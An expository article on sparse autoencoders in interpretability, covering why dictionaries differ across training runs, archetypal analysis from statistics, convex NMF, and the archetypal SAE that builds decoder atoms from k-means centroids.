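# Archetypal sparse autoencoders and the convex-hull constraint on decoder atoms

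## Sparse autoencoders and why two training runs disagree

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help interpret neural networks by breaking a network's internal activity into a few active directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Two SAEs trained on the same data often learn different dictionaries, sometimes differing in most of their entries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues introduced the archetypal SAE in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) to address this problem. It requires every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of data points, or close to one.

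### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector of $d$ numbers, called an activation, for every token of text (a word or a piece of one) or every patch of an image. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, $d$ is 768. Stacking $n$ activations as rows gives the data matrix $A$.

Individual coordinates of an activation are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. SAEs are based on the hypothesis that the meaningful units are directions in the $d$-dimensional activation space, and that only a few of them matter for any one input.

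An SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies an activation $x$ by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function, which yields $m$ codes, all non-negative and mostly zero. The decoder is a matrix $D$ with $m$ rows. Each row is an atom, the direction that one learned feature contributes. The reconstruction is the sum of the atoms weighted by their codes, $\hat{x} = zD$, or for the whole dataset

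$$A \approx ZD.$$

(Most implementations also add a constant bias vector.) Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce the squared error $\|A - ZD\|_F^2$. The dictionary is usually much larger than $d$. A typical research size is 16,384 atoms for GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million atoms on GPT-4. With so many atoms, low error alone is easy to achieve and not very informative, so the method also needs a way to force most codes to zero.

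SAE designs differ mainly in how they do that. Suppose the encoder's raw outputs for four atoms are 3.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 1.1.

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty** sets negative values to zero, leaving 3.0, 0.4, 0 and 1.1, and adds $\lambda\|z\|_1$, a multiple of the sum of the codes, to the loss. Training then pushes weak codes toward zero. It also pushes down the codes that ought to be large, which hurts reconstruction.
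- **TopK** keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. With $k = 2$ the codes are 3.0, 0, 0 and 1.1. The loss needs no penalty, and the sparsity level is whatever the researcher picks.
- **JumpReLU** gives each atom its own learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so thresholds of 1.5 would leave only the 3.0. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, pair it with an L0 penalty, which counts the non-zero codes and ignores their size. A count has no useful gradient with respect to the threshold, so they train with an approximate one.

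Another problem with the L1 penalty is that rescaling alone can lower it. Halving every code and doubling the length of every atom halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that this is why SAE training usually fixes atoms at length one. An atom in a standard SAE therefore represents only a direction, which can point anywhere.

### Hulls, cosines and R²

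Picture three pins on a board with a rubber band stretched around them. The triangle inside the band is the convex hull of the pins: every weighted average of the three points, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. Now put a small lamp on the board, outside the triangle, at the origin, and narrow its beam until it just covers the triangle. The beam is the conic hull. It contains every non-negative combination of the points, with no limit on the sum of the weights, so it starts at the lamp and runs on forever. In symbols, for points stored as the rows of $A$,

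$$\text{conv}(A) = \{vA : v \ge 0,\ \textstyle\sum_i v_i = 1\}, \qquad \text{cone}(A) = \{vA : v \ge 0\}.$$

Because SAE codes are non-negative, every reconstruction $zD$ lies in the conic hull of the atoms.

Cosine similarity compares two directions and ignores length: $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v \,/\, (\|u\|\|v\|)$. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Reconstruction quality usually appears as R², also known as explained variance:

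$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always outputs the mean scores 0.

### Measuring whether two dictionaries agree

The order of atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary. Atom 12 in one run may correspond to atom 9,407 in another, so comparing row by row is useless. The usual remedy has four steps: scale every atom to length one, compute the cosine between every atom of one dictionary and every atom of the other, find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total, and take the average over the pairs:

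$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(D_i, D'_{\pi(i)}),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all pairings.

In a two-dimensional example, two training runs each learn a dictionary of three atoms. Run 1 learns (2, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 1), and run 2 learns (4, 3), (0, 2) and (−3, 4). The table below shows the cosines between the two runs' atoms after scaling to length one, with run 1 in the rows and run 2 in the columns.

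| | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| (0, 1) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Three atoms allow six pairings. The best one is the diagonal, with a total of 2.40 and a stability of 0.80. Both runs found the direction (0, 1) exactly, but the best pairing doesn't match it with itself, because that would leave worse partners for the other atoms and a total of at most 2.08. Picking the highest remaining cosine each time is even worse, giving 1.00, 0.96 and then −0.60, for an average of 0.45. With thousands of atoms there are too many pairings to list, but the Hungarian algorithm, an assignment method from the 1950s, finds the best one efficiently.

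A looser score drops the one-to-one rule and pairs each atom with its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary. In the example, the best cosines for run 1 are 0.80, 0.96 and 1.00, an average of 0.92. Two atoms of run 1 share a nearest neighbor, and (−0.6, 0.8) has no effect on the score. The nearest-neighbor score is never lower than the matched one. On real dictionaries the gap tends to be small, since the best matching pairs most atoms with their nearest neighbors, and the looser score takes much less computation.

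The formula of Fel and colleagues lets an atom match the reverse of another. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take absolute values of the cosines, which has the same effect. Allowing these matches would raise the toy score from 0.80 to 0.85. This is slightly odd for SAEs, because their codes can't be negative, so an atom and its reverse push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

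Averaging can also obscure how individual atoms changed. Fel and colleagues trained TopK SAEs four times on DINOv2, a vision model, changing only the random seed, and got a stability of around 0.5. They interpreted this, as a first approximation, as half the concepts surviving and half being replaced by unrelated ones. But a score of 0.5 would also fit a dictionary in which every atom had turned by 60 degrees. Distinguishing these cases requires the individual cosines.

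### What was known in early 2025

A month before the archetypal method appeared, Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied this disagreement between training runs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the first 8 billion tokens of its training text. Every run saw the same data in the same order, and only the random initial weights differed.

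They ran the Hungarian matching twice, once on the encoder's vectors and once on the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this test, two runs on Pythia shared 42% of their features. For an SAE with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%.

The cosine similarities between matched features formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of pairs with little in common. This suggests that some features recur across runs and others don't, rather than that all features drift by a similar amount. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a given one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and larger $k$ lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it.

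Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK SAEs agreed less across seeds than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at matched sparsity. Earlier work had reported over 90% overlap on GPT-2, but for ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local optima, so that where training ends depends on where it starts. In the conference version (2026), they also conjecture that TopK may increase the disagreement because its output jumps when one atom displaces another from the top $k$.

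Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion a few months later. On the same Pythia model, they measured an average matched cosine of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which were among the most consistent designs in their comparison. The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because an average cosine and a share of features above a threshold are different quantities (the toy dictionaries average 0.80, yet all three of their pairs exceed 0.7). Song and colleagues also trained smaller dictionaries and picked the settings that gave each design its highest consistency.

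That doesn't explain why the ranking of TopK and ReLU flips. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, relay a suggestion that the studies had different numbers of dead atoms. An atom that never activates gets almost no training signal and stays near its random starting direction, so a design with many dead atoms will score badly on any average over the whole dictionary.

### Stable and unstable features

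The most detailed study so far is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, identical except for their initial weights, on one layer of GPT-2. For each atom of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called an atom stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, an atom reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. Many atoms recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none.

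Their comparison of SAE types at similar sparsity supports Paulo and Belrose's ranking, at least for GPT-2, and shows the tradeoff that comes with the extra agreement between training runs.

| SAE type | Active codes per token | R² | Unstable atoms | Stable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU + L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

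As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of the TopK dictionary fell, then leveled off at around 8%.

The unstable atoms matter little to the reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of them, R² barely changed, whereas switching off stable atoms reduced it far more. The unstable sets were four times as large because unstable atoms fire less often. Automatically generated descriptions mention a "substring" for 39% of unstable atoms and 11% of stable ones. Unstable atoms typically respond to words that begin with certain letters, while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles.

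The unstable atoms jointly occupy the same region of space from run to run, even though the individual atoms don't recur. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms also account well for the unstable atoms of other runs, which is evidence that they aren't just noise. Similarly, two surveyors can choose different axes and still describe the same ground, because any two non-parallel axes are enough to give positions on a flat map.

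Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them pointing in generic directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost every time. Atoms for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the runs agreed much better than chance on the plane itself. This shows that the mechanism is enough to produce instability, but the researchers acknowledge that some unstable features in real models may arise in other ways.

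They also avoided the trade-off in the table by pooling atoms from many runs, keeping the ones that recurred most, and briefly retraining. The resulting dictionary was much more stable and kept nearly the same R², but producing it requires training several SAEs.

### Why disagreement matters, and what can differ between runs

Much of the interest in SAEs comes from hoping to list everything a model represents and check the list for, say, features related to deception. This assumes that the SAE's dictionary is a set of facts about the model. If a second training run would replace more than half of the entries, failing to find a feature in the first dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

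Finding a feature in one run is also not enough to show that the model has a unit for it. One of Paulo and Belrose's atoms did track something real in the text. It fired on abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activations well. But its cosine similarity with its matched atom in the other run was only 0.10. Good descriptions don't solve this problem, since Gerasimov and colleagues got high description scores from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, where hardly any features were stable.

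Disagreement between runs also makes feature labels hard to reuse. Song and colleagues point out that labeling features takes a lot of work, and the labels carry over to a new SAE only if its features can be matched to the old ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

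Agreement is not enough by itself, though. A procedure that ignored the data and returned the same fixed list of directions every time would have a perfect stability of 1 and tell nobody anything about the model. So a stability score means little without R² next to it, and without knowing what the researchers allowed to vary between the runs. Broadly there are three candidates:

- **Initial weights.** Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all vary these and hold the data order fixed.
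- **Batch order.** The same activations arrive in a different sequence, which sends training along a different path from the same starting point.
- **The data sample.** Fel and colleagues saw similar instability after perturbing 5% or 10% of the dataset. The amount of data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B, a Google model. By Paulo and Belrose's criterion the share of matching features was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference.

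Shared initial weights are easy to overlook when comparing SAEs. One group reported good matches between SAEs trained on neighboring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the SAEs' developers at DeepMind that all the SAEs had started from the same random seed, and concluded that the good matches probably depended on it. Brzozowski and Chung raise the same concern about archetypal SAEs, whose published runs varied the batch order but started from identical dictionaries.

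## Archetypal analysis in statistics from 1994

The idea of building dictionary entries out of data points comes from statistics and predates its use in SAEs by three decades. It grew out of a problem in ozone modeling. The US Environmental Protection Agency had funded detailed computer models of how ozone forms in the lower atmosphere, and simulating one day took about a day of computing. Researchers could simulate only a few days per project, so they needed days that could represent all the others. In *Archetypal Analysis*, Cutler and Breiman (1994) developed a general method that finds a few extreme types in a dataset and describes every data point as a blend of them.

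The usual tool for such summaries is principal component analysis (PCA), which picks perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Its output can be hard to interpret. Cutler and Breiman applied it to six head measurements of 200 Swiss soldiers, from a project to design face masks. Some of the resulting patterns had a negative distance between two points on the head, which is impossible in a weighted average of real heads.

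### The problem in full

Let the data matrix $A$ hold $n$ data points $x_i$ as rows, and pick a number $m$ of archetypes. Each archetype $D_j$ is a weighted average of data points, and each data point's approximation is a weighted average of archetypes:

$$D_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ji}\,x_i, \qquad \hat{x}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} Z_{ij}\,D_j.$$

All weights are non-negative, and every row of $W$ and every row of $Z$ sums to one. Within those limits, the method chooses $W$ and $Z$ to minimize the residual sum of squares (RSS):

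$$\text{RSS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 = \|A - ZWA\|_F^2.$$

$D$ and $Z$ play the same roles as an SAE's dictionary and codes, but archetypal analysis has no encoder. It finds the codes for each data point by solving a separate small optimization problem.

The convex hull of the archetypes lies inside the convex hull of the data. A data point inside the archetypes' hull has zero error, and the best approximation of a point outside it is the nearest point on that hull. The residual sum of squares is therefore the sum of squared distances from the data points to the archetypes' hull, and minimizing it favors archetypes far from the center of the data.

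### Three kinds of day in Los Angeles

One of Cutler and Breiman's examples is a small version of the ozone problem. The data cover 330 days of 1976 in the Los Angeles Basin and have nine variables, including ozone, temperature, humidity, wind speed, visibility and the height of the inversion layer (warm air that traps pollution beneath it). Cutler and Breiman rescaled each variable to mean 0 and variance 1, then fitted three archetypes.

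The first archetype is a typical hot summer day. Its ozone level is at the 92nd percentile of the 330 readings, its temperature and humidity are also high, and its visibility and inversion height are low. The second is harder to interpret, although differences in wind and pressure suggest a link to air moving through the basin. The third seems to represent cooler days toward winter.

Each day has three codes that sum to one, so Cutler and Breiman could plot it as a point in a triangle with an archetype at each corner. Summer days clustered near the first corner. Spring days mostly mixed the first and third archetypes, fall days the first and second, and winter days the second and third.

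They also predicted each variable from the three codes to check how much of the original data the codes retained. The predictions were good for most variables, with an R² of 0.85 for ozone and 0.93 for the temperature at the base of the inversion, but R² was only 0.45 for wind speed and 0.37 for visibility.

### Fitting by alternation

The error depends on the product $ZW$, which makes the problem non-convex. As Bauckhage (2014), in *A Note on Archetypal Analysis and the Approximation of Convex Hulls*, points out, it is convex in either matrix while the other stays fixed, but not in both together. (A convex problem has no local minima that are worse than the best one.) Cutler and Breiman therefore alternate between the two:

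1. Pick $m$ data points at random as the starting archetypes.
2. Hold the archetypes fixed. For each data point, find the codes that bring the blend of archetypes closest to it.
3. Hold the codes fixed and update the archetypes one at a time. For archetype $j$, subtract the contribution of the other archetypes from each data point, leaving $r_i = x_i - \sum_{l \ne j} Z_{il} D_l$. The best position without any constraint would be

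$$t_j = \frac{\sum_i Z_{ij}\, r_i}{\sum_i Z_{ij}^2},$$

and the new archetype is the point of the data's convex hull nearest to $t_j$.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the RSS barely falls.

Steps 2 and 3 both require finding the point of a hull nearest to some target. Cutler and Breiman used a standard solver for least squares with non-negative weights. To make the weights sum to one, they appended the same large number $M$ as an extra coordinate to the target and to every point of the hull. This adds a term $M^2(1 - \sum_i w_i)^2$ to the squared error, which heavily penalizes weights $w$ whose sum is far from one.

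Neither step increases the RSS, but the procedure can stop at any point where neither step reduces it, and that point may not be the best solution overall.

Faster solvers have since appeared. Mørup and Hansen (2012), in *Archetypal analysis for machine learning and data mining*, take small downhill steps and restore the constraints after each one. Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*, recommend gradient methods of this kind as the default for large datasets, because the computation per step grows only linearly with the number of data points, dimensions and archetypes. When archetypal analysis is part of a larger model, they recommend passing unconstrained numbers through a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one, so that the model can be trained with ordinary gradient methods.

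### Where the archetypes lie

Cutler and Breiman proved three results about the location of archetypes:

- With one archetype, the best choice is the mean of the data.
- With more than one archetype but fewer than the hull has vertices, some optimal set of archetypes lies entirely on the hull's boundary.
- With one archetype at every vertex, the RSS is zero.

The middle result holds because an archetype strictly inside the data's hull can be moved directly away from another archetype until it reaches the boundary. The new archetypes' hull contains the old one, so no data point is farther from the new hull than it was from the old.

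This shows that moving an archetype outward never makes the fit worse, but it doesn't rule out an optimal archetype in the interior. *Consistency of archetypal analysis* (Osting, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one corner of an optimal triangle lies in the interior. Later descriptions often leave out this possibility. Both Bauckhage and the 2025 survey describe archetypes as always being on the boundary.

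### The corners of a square

The four corners of the unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), are enough to see how this works.

The best single archetype is the center. Each corner is at a squared distance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 from it, so the RSS over the four corners is 2. With four archetypes, one on each corner, the RSS is 0.

With two archetypes, the hull is a line segment. If the segment is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), two corners lie on it and the other two are each at a squared distance of 0.5, so the RSS is 1. If the segment runs from (0, 0.5) to (1, 0.5), joining the midpoints of two opposite sides, all four corners are at a distance of 0.5, so the RSS is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The other diagonal and the other midline also give an RSS of 1.

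No other segment does as well. The squared distances from the corners to an infinite line add up to 1 if the line passes through the center, and to more if it doesn't. A segment inside the square can match that only if it contains the point on its line closest to each corner, and only the two diagonals and two midlines do. A segment tilted partway between them, from (0, 0.25) to (1, 0.75), has an RSS of 1.025. There are therefore exactly four best solutions, with worse ones in between.

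The algorithm's starting point determines which of the four it returns. There are six ways to pick two corners as starting archetypes. Four are pairs of neighbors, and these lead to a midline. From (0, 0) and (1, 0), for example, step 2 assigns the two left corners to one archetype and the two right corners to the other, and step 3 moves each archetype to the average of its corners. The other two pairs are opposite corners, which the algorithm leaves in place, giving a diagonal. If the starting pair is chosen at random, two thirds of runs therefore end on a midline and one third on a diagonal.

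All of these runs reach the lowest possible RSS, but they find different archetypes. If the origin is at the center of the square, the matched-cosine stability is 0.71 between a diagonal and a midline and 0 between the two diagonals. The data are identical in every run, and both the archetypes and the codes satisfy the strictest version of the constraint, so a hull constraint by itself doesn't make the solution unique.

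With three archetypes, choosing three of the corners gives an RSS of 0.5, the squared distance from the fourth corner to the diagonal. Choosing (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) lowers the RSS to 0.4, because the two remaining corners are each at a squared distance of 0.2 from their triangle. The best archetypes are therefore not always data points. They also move as their number grows, and Cutler and Breiman warn that a solution with three archetypes need not contain the solution with two.

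Ties can be far more numerous in higher dimensions than they are for a square. One example is fitting three archetypes to ten data points of length one, all at right angles to one another. Bauckhage's analysis implies that splitting the points into any three groups and placing an archetype at the center of each group gives an RSS of 10 − 3 = 7. No approximation built from three vectors can achieve a lower RSS on these points, so all 9,330 such splits are optimal.

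This is consistent with Mørup and Hansen's claim that archetypal analysis shares the uniqueness of the singular value decomposition, the factorization behind PCA, because their result concerns a narrower ambiguity. In an unconstrained factorization $A \approx ZD$, any invertible matrix $P$ gives another factorization, $(ZP^{-1})(PD)$, with the same reconstruction. The constraints of archetypal analysis rule this out, apart from reordering, if each archetype meets two conditions. It must be built using some data point that no other archetype uses, and it must be the only archetype used to reconstruct some data point. The diagonals and midlines of the square all meet these conditions, but they give different reconstructions with the same total error, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

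### Local minima and restarts

On real data, runs can also end in worse solutions. Cutler and Breiman measured how often this happens by fitting each of three datasets from 500 random starts. The table gives the share of starts that ended in a local minimum with a higher RSS than the best solution found.

| Dataset | Points × variables | 2 archetypes | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' heads | 200 × 6 | 0% | 27% | 51% | 73% |
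| Los Angeles air pollution | 330 × 9 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Temperature curves from a fusion reactor | 40 × 35 | 0% | 37% | 73% | 76% |

The problem grows with the number of archetypes. At this scale it was easy to handle, because the best solution always appeared within the first five starts and each start took less than 15 seconds on a 1990s workstation. An SAE has thousands of atoms and takes much longer to train, so hundreds of restarts aren't realistic. Restarts also don't resolve ties like those in the square, where no run is better than another.

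Choosing better starting points also helps. Mørup and Hansen's FurthestSum procedure picks the first archetype at random, then repeatedly adds the data point with the largest total distance to those already chosen. On the square, this always selects two opposite corners, which reduces the possible answers from four to two. The random first pick determines which of the two results.

Alcacer and colleagues recommend checking whether the archetypes agree across runs, since runs with nearly the same error can have quite different archetypes. They also use this check to decide how many archetypes to fit. For an aerial image of farmland in Indiana, with measurements at 200 wavelengths for each pixel, six was the largest number of archetypes they could recover reliably. There is still no generally accepted rule for choosing the number.

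### Outliers and scaling

Archetypes tend to sit on the boundary of the data, so a few unusual points can have a large effect on them. Cutler and Breiman note this and suggest peeling off the outermost layers of the hull as a possible remedy. Later versions of the method give less weight to points with large errors.

Adding a fifth point at (5, 0.5) to the square shows how strong the effect can be. With two archetypes, the best segment now runs from (0, 0.5) to (5, 0.5), with an RSS of 1, so one archetype is the outlier itself. Every other segment has a higher RSS, so this single outlier also breaks the tie and makes the solution unique.

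Noise is less harmful when the data contain clear examples of the pure types. Chan, Mitchell and Cram (2003), in *Archetypal analysis of galaxy spectra*, mixed the spectra of five star populations of different ages to create 900 artificial galaxy spectra. Five archetypes recovered the five original spectra to machine precision. Four archetypes recovered the two youngest populations essentially unchanged but merged the three oldest, whose spectra are more alike, into two blends. Chan and colleagues then added random noise, simulated cosmic-ray spikes and leftover light from the night sky. The archetypes generally stayed close to the originals, but the codes became much less accurate, especially for the older populations.

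In other datasets every observation is already a mixture, so the pure types lie outside the hull and the original method can't recover them. Mørup and Hansen proposed a relaxed version, in which the weights that define an archetype can sum to anything between $1 - \delta$ and $1 + \delta$. This multiplies a point of the hull by that sum, which moves the archetype toward or away from the origin. Alcacer and colleagues note that $\delta$ needs tuning and that the right value may differ between archetypes.

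Shifting all the data by the same vector or multiplying it all by the same number doesn't change the optimal weights, but rescaling variables separately does, because it changes which errors count most. Cutler and Breiman standardized the head and pollution data but not the fusion data, and offered no general rule beyond "one's sense about the data."

### What more data can settle

Osting and colleagues studied how the archetypes change as the number of samples grows. They compared two sets of archetypes by matching them one to one, as the stability score does, but used the largest distance between matched archetypes instead of the average cosine.

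Suppose the data come from a distribution with bounded support, meaning that all possible values lie within a finite region. If the ideal problem, with unlimited data, has a single best set of archetypes, the archetypes fitted to samples converge to it as the sample grows. If it has several, the guarantee is only that some subsequence of the fitted sets converges to one of them. The quality of the fit converges in both cases.

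For points spread evenly over a disk, the best three archetypes form an equilateral triangle with its corners on the disk's edge, and every rotation of that triangle is equally good. In simulations with up to about 30,000 points, the fitted triangles became closer to equilateral as the number of points grew. But the problem doesn't determine the triangle's orientation, so two large samples could give very different archetypes.

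The speed of convergence depends on the dimension. For data that fill a convex region of $d$ dimensions without thin spots, Osting and colleagues bound the excess error (measured as a root mean square) by a multiple of

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

Halving this bound takes roughly four times as much data in two dimensions. It would take about $2^{768}$ times as much in the 768 dimensions of a GPT-2 activation, so the guarantee has no practical value for such activations. Actual convergence may be much faster, since the bound is only an upper limit and real activations don't fill the space evenly.

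For distributions with unbounded support, such as the normal distribution, the method is inconsistent. As the sample grows, new points land farther out and the convex hull keeps expanding, so the archetypes don't converge. Osting and colleagues fix this by adding a penalty, $\alpha$ times the variance of the archetypes, which keeps them from drifting outward. With 30,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, the triangle formed by three archetypes had an area of 233 without the penalty and about 39 with $\alpha = 0.1$. Too large a penalty pulls all the archetypes toward the mean, so they no longer represent extremes.

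These theorems are about exact optimal solutions on fresh samples. They don't address the disagreement between SAEs trained on the same data from different initial weights, which is closer to the problem of ties and local minima.

### Convex non-negative matrix factorization

The archetypal SAE takes its name from Cutler and Breiman's method, but it has a closer relative. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a data matrix as $A \approx ZD$ with no negative numbers in any of the three matrices. That suits word counts and pixel brightness, but not data with mixed signs. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, introduced two variants that allow mixed signs. Semi-NMF requires only the codes to be non-negative, and the atoms can be any vectors. Convex NMF also requires each atom to be a weighted average of data points:

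$$A \approx ZWA, \qquad W \ge 0,\ Z \ge 0.$$

This is the formula of archetypal analysis, except that the codes in $Z$ no longer have to sum to one. The rows of $W$ can still sum to one without making the reconstruction worse because, as in an SAE, multiplying an atom by a positive constant and dividing its codes by the same constant doesn't change the reconstruction.

In archetypal analysis, every reconstruction lies in the convex hull of the archetypes. Convex NMF drops the constraint that the codes sum to one, so its reconstructions can lie anywhere in the conic hull of the atoms. If the unit square's lower left corner is at the origin, convex NMF can reconstruct all four corners exactly with two atoms, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), whereas archetypal analysis needs four archetypes. The directions of the two atoms are unique here, because only atoms along the two axes can reconstruct both (1,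 0) and (0, 1).

That uniqueness depends on the position of the origin. If the square is centered at the origin, any three atoms that form a triangle around the center can reconstruct every point with zero error, since their conic hull is the whole plane, and there are infinitely many such triples. Unlike convex NMF, archetypal analysis gives the same answer wherever the square is.

Ding and colleagues fit the model by multiplying each entry of $Z$ and $W$ by a non-negative factor, which keeps every entry non-negative. Let $K = AA^\top$ hold the inner products between all pairs of data points, and split it into its positive and negative parts, $K = K^+ - K^-$. The update for the codes is then

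$$Z_{ij} \leftarrow Z_{ij}\sqrt{\frac{(K^+W^\top + ZWK^-W^\top)_{ij}}{(K^-W^\top + ZWK^+W^\top)_{ij}}}.$$

The fraction is above one when raising the code would reduce the error, and below one when lowering it would. The update for $W$ has a similar form. As with Cutler and Breiman's algorithm, the error never rises, but the algorithm may not reach the best solution. Ding and colleagues start from a k-means clustering, which divides the data into groups around their averages (centroids). They add a small constant to each entry because an entry that starts at zero would stay at zero when multiplied.

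In their small example with seven data points and two atoms, constraining the atoms made the fit about 10% worse. The residual was 0.3088 for convex NMF, compared with 0.2794 for the best possible fit of that size and almost the same for semi-NMF. But the atoms of convex NMF were very close to the k-means centroids, only 0.08 away, while those of semi-NMF were 0.53 away. On all seven real datasets, most of them text, convex NMF grouped the data slightly less accurately than semi-NMF. Its codes were sparser, with 49% to 64% non-zero, against at least 82% for semi-NMF. An SAE that uses 64 of its 16,384 atoms for each token is far sparser than either.

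The relationship to SAEs is easiest to see by comparing the constraints.

| Method | Atoms | Codes for one data point | Region the reconstruction can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Averages of clusters | One code is 1, the rest are 0 | The atoms themselves |
| Archetypal analysis | Weighted averages of data points | Non-negative, sum to one | Convex hull of the atoms |
| Convex NMF | Weighted averages of data points | Non-negative | Conic hull of the atoms |
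| Semi-NMF | Any vectors | Non-negative | Conic hull of the atoms |
| Standard SAE | Any directions | Non-negative, mostly zero | Part of the conic hull of the atoms |

Apart from its bias terms, a standard SAE is essentially semi-NMF with sparse codes and a trained encoder. Requiring the atoms to be weighted averages of data points turns semi-NMF into convex NMF and a standard SAE into an archetypal one. The codes can still have any non-negative size, so a TopK SAE can give an input the codes 3.0 and 1.1, which archetypal analysis does not allow.

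In archetypal analysis, archetypes can't exactly reconstruct a data point outside their convex hull, so they have to move outward to fit it. When codes can be large, an atom at (1, 0) can reconstruct a data point at (2, 0) with a code of 2, so it doesn't have to move to the edge of the data. Alcacer and colleagues make a similar point about archetypal SAEs, whose atoms are mixtures of cluster centers and don't represent extremes as archetypes do. In Ding and colleagues' example, the atoms closely match k-means centroids, which suggests that they may resemble typical points more than extreme ones.

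Neither older method could run unchanged on a neural network's activations. An archetypal SAE may draw on more than 100 million data points, and the table of inner products that convex NMF uses would then have over $10^{16}$ entries. Even storing one weight per data point for each of thousands of atoms is impractical, so the SAE version must first replace the data with a much smaller set of points.

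## February 2025: building decoder atoms from data points

In a standard SAE the decoder matrix $D$ is a free table of numbers, so training can move each atom anywhere. Fel and colleagues calculate $D$ from the data instead. The encoder and the rule that makes the codes sparse stay the same, so the method fits TopK, JumpReLU and other SAE designs. It starts from the formula that archetypal analysis uses for its archetypes:

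$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ji} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ji} = 1.$$

Row $j$ of $W$ holds the mixing weights of atom $j$, and the two conditions make the atom a weighted average of activations. The set of all such rows is called the simplex. Training adjusts the weights, which changes the atoms.

### From 250 million activations to 32,000 points

This formula has one weight for every pair of an atom and an activation. For DINOv2, Fel and colleagues used 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, each cut into 14 × 14 patches, which gives about 250 million activations. Their default dictionary has 3,840 atoms, five times the 768 dimensions of an activation. $W$ would then have nearly a trillion entries and take up almost 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Gradients and the optimizer's running averages would raise the total to several times that, and every training step would have to combine $W$ with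 the entire dataset.

In principle most of the data is unnecessary. The corners of the convex hull, its extreme points, determine the whole hull, so any mixture of activations is also a mixture of extreme points alone. But finding the extreme points of so many activations in so many dimensions is itself impractical. Fel and colleagues settle for a substitute. They run k-means on the full dataset and keep the 32,000 centroids as the rows of a new matrix $C$, the anchor points. The dictionary becomes

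$$D = WC,$$

where $W$ now has 32,000 columns. This is the archetypal SAE, or A-SAE. A centroid is an average of activations, and an average of averages is still an average, so every atom stays inside the convex hull of the data.

With 3,840 atoms, $W$ shrinks to 123 million entries, which is manageable but still 42 times as many as in the free decoder it replaces. The constraint therefore adds parameters even though it limits where atoms can go. It also adds computation, because each training step has to multiply $W$ by $C$ before decoding. This takes about as much arithmetic as decoding 32,000 activations with an ordinary matrix product.

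The archetypal SAE has this overhead only during training. According to the Kempner Institute's *Relaxed Archetypal Dictionary*, a documentation page for the researchers' software library, switching the model to evaluation mode merges all the pieces into a single matrix, leaving the SAE with an ordinary decoder.

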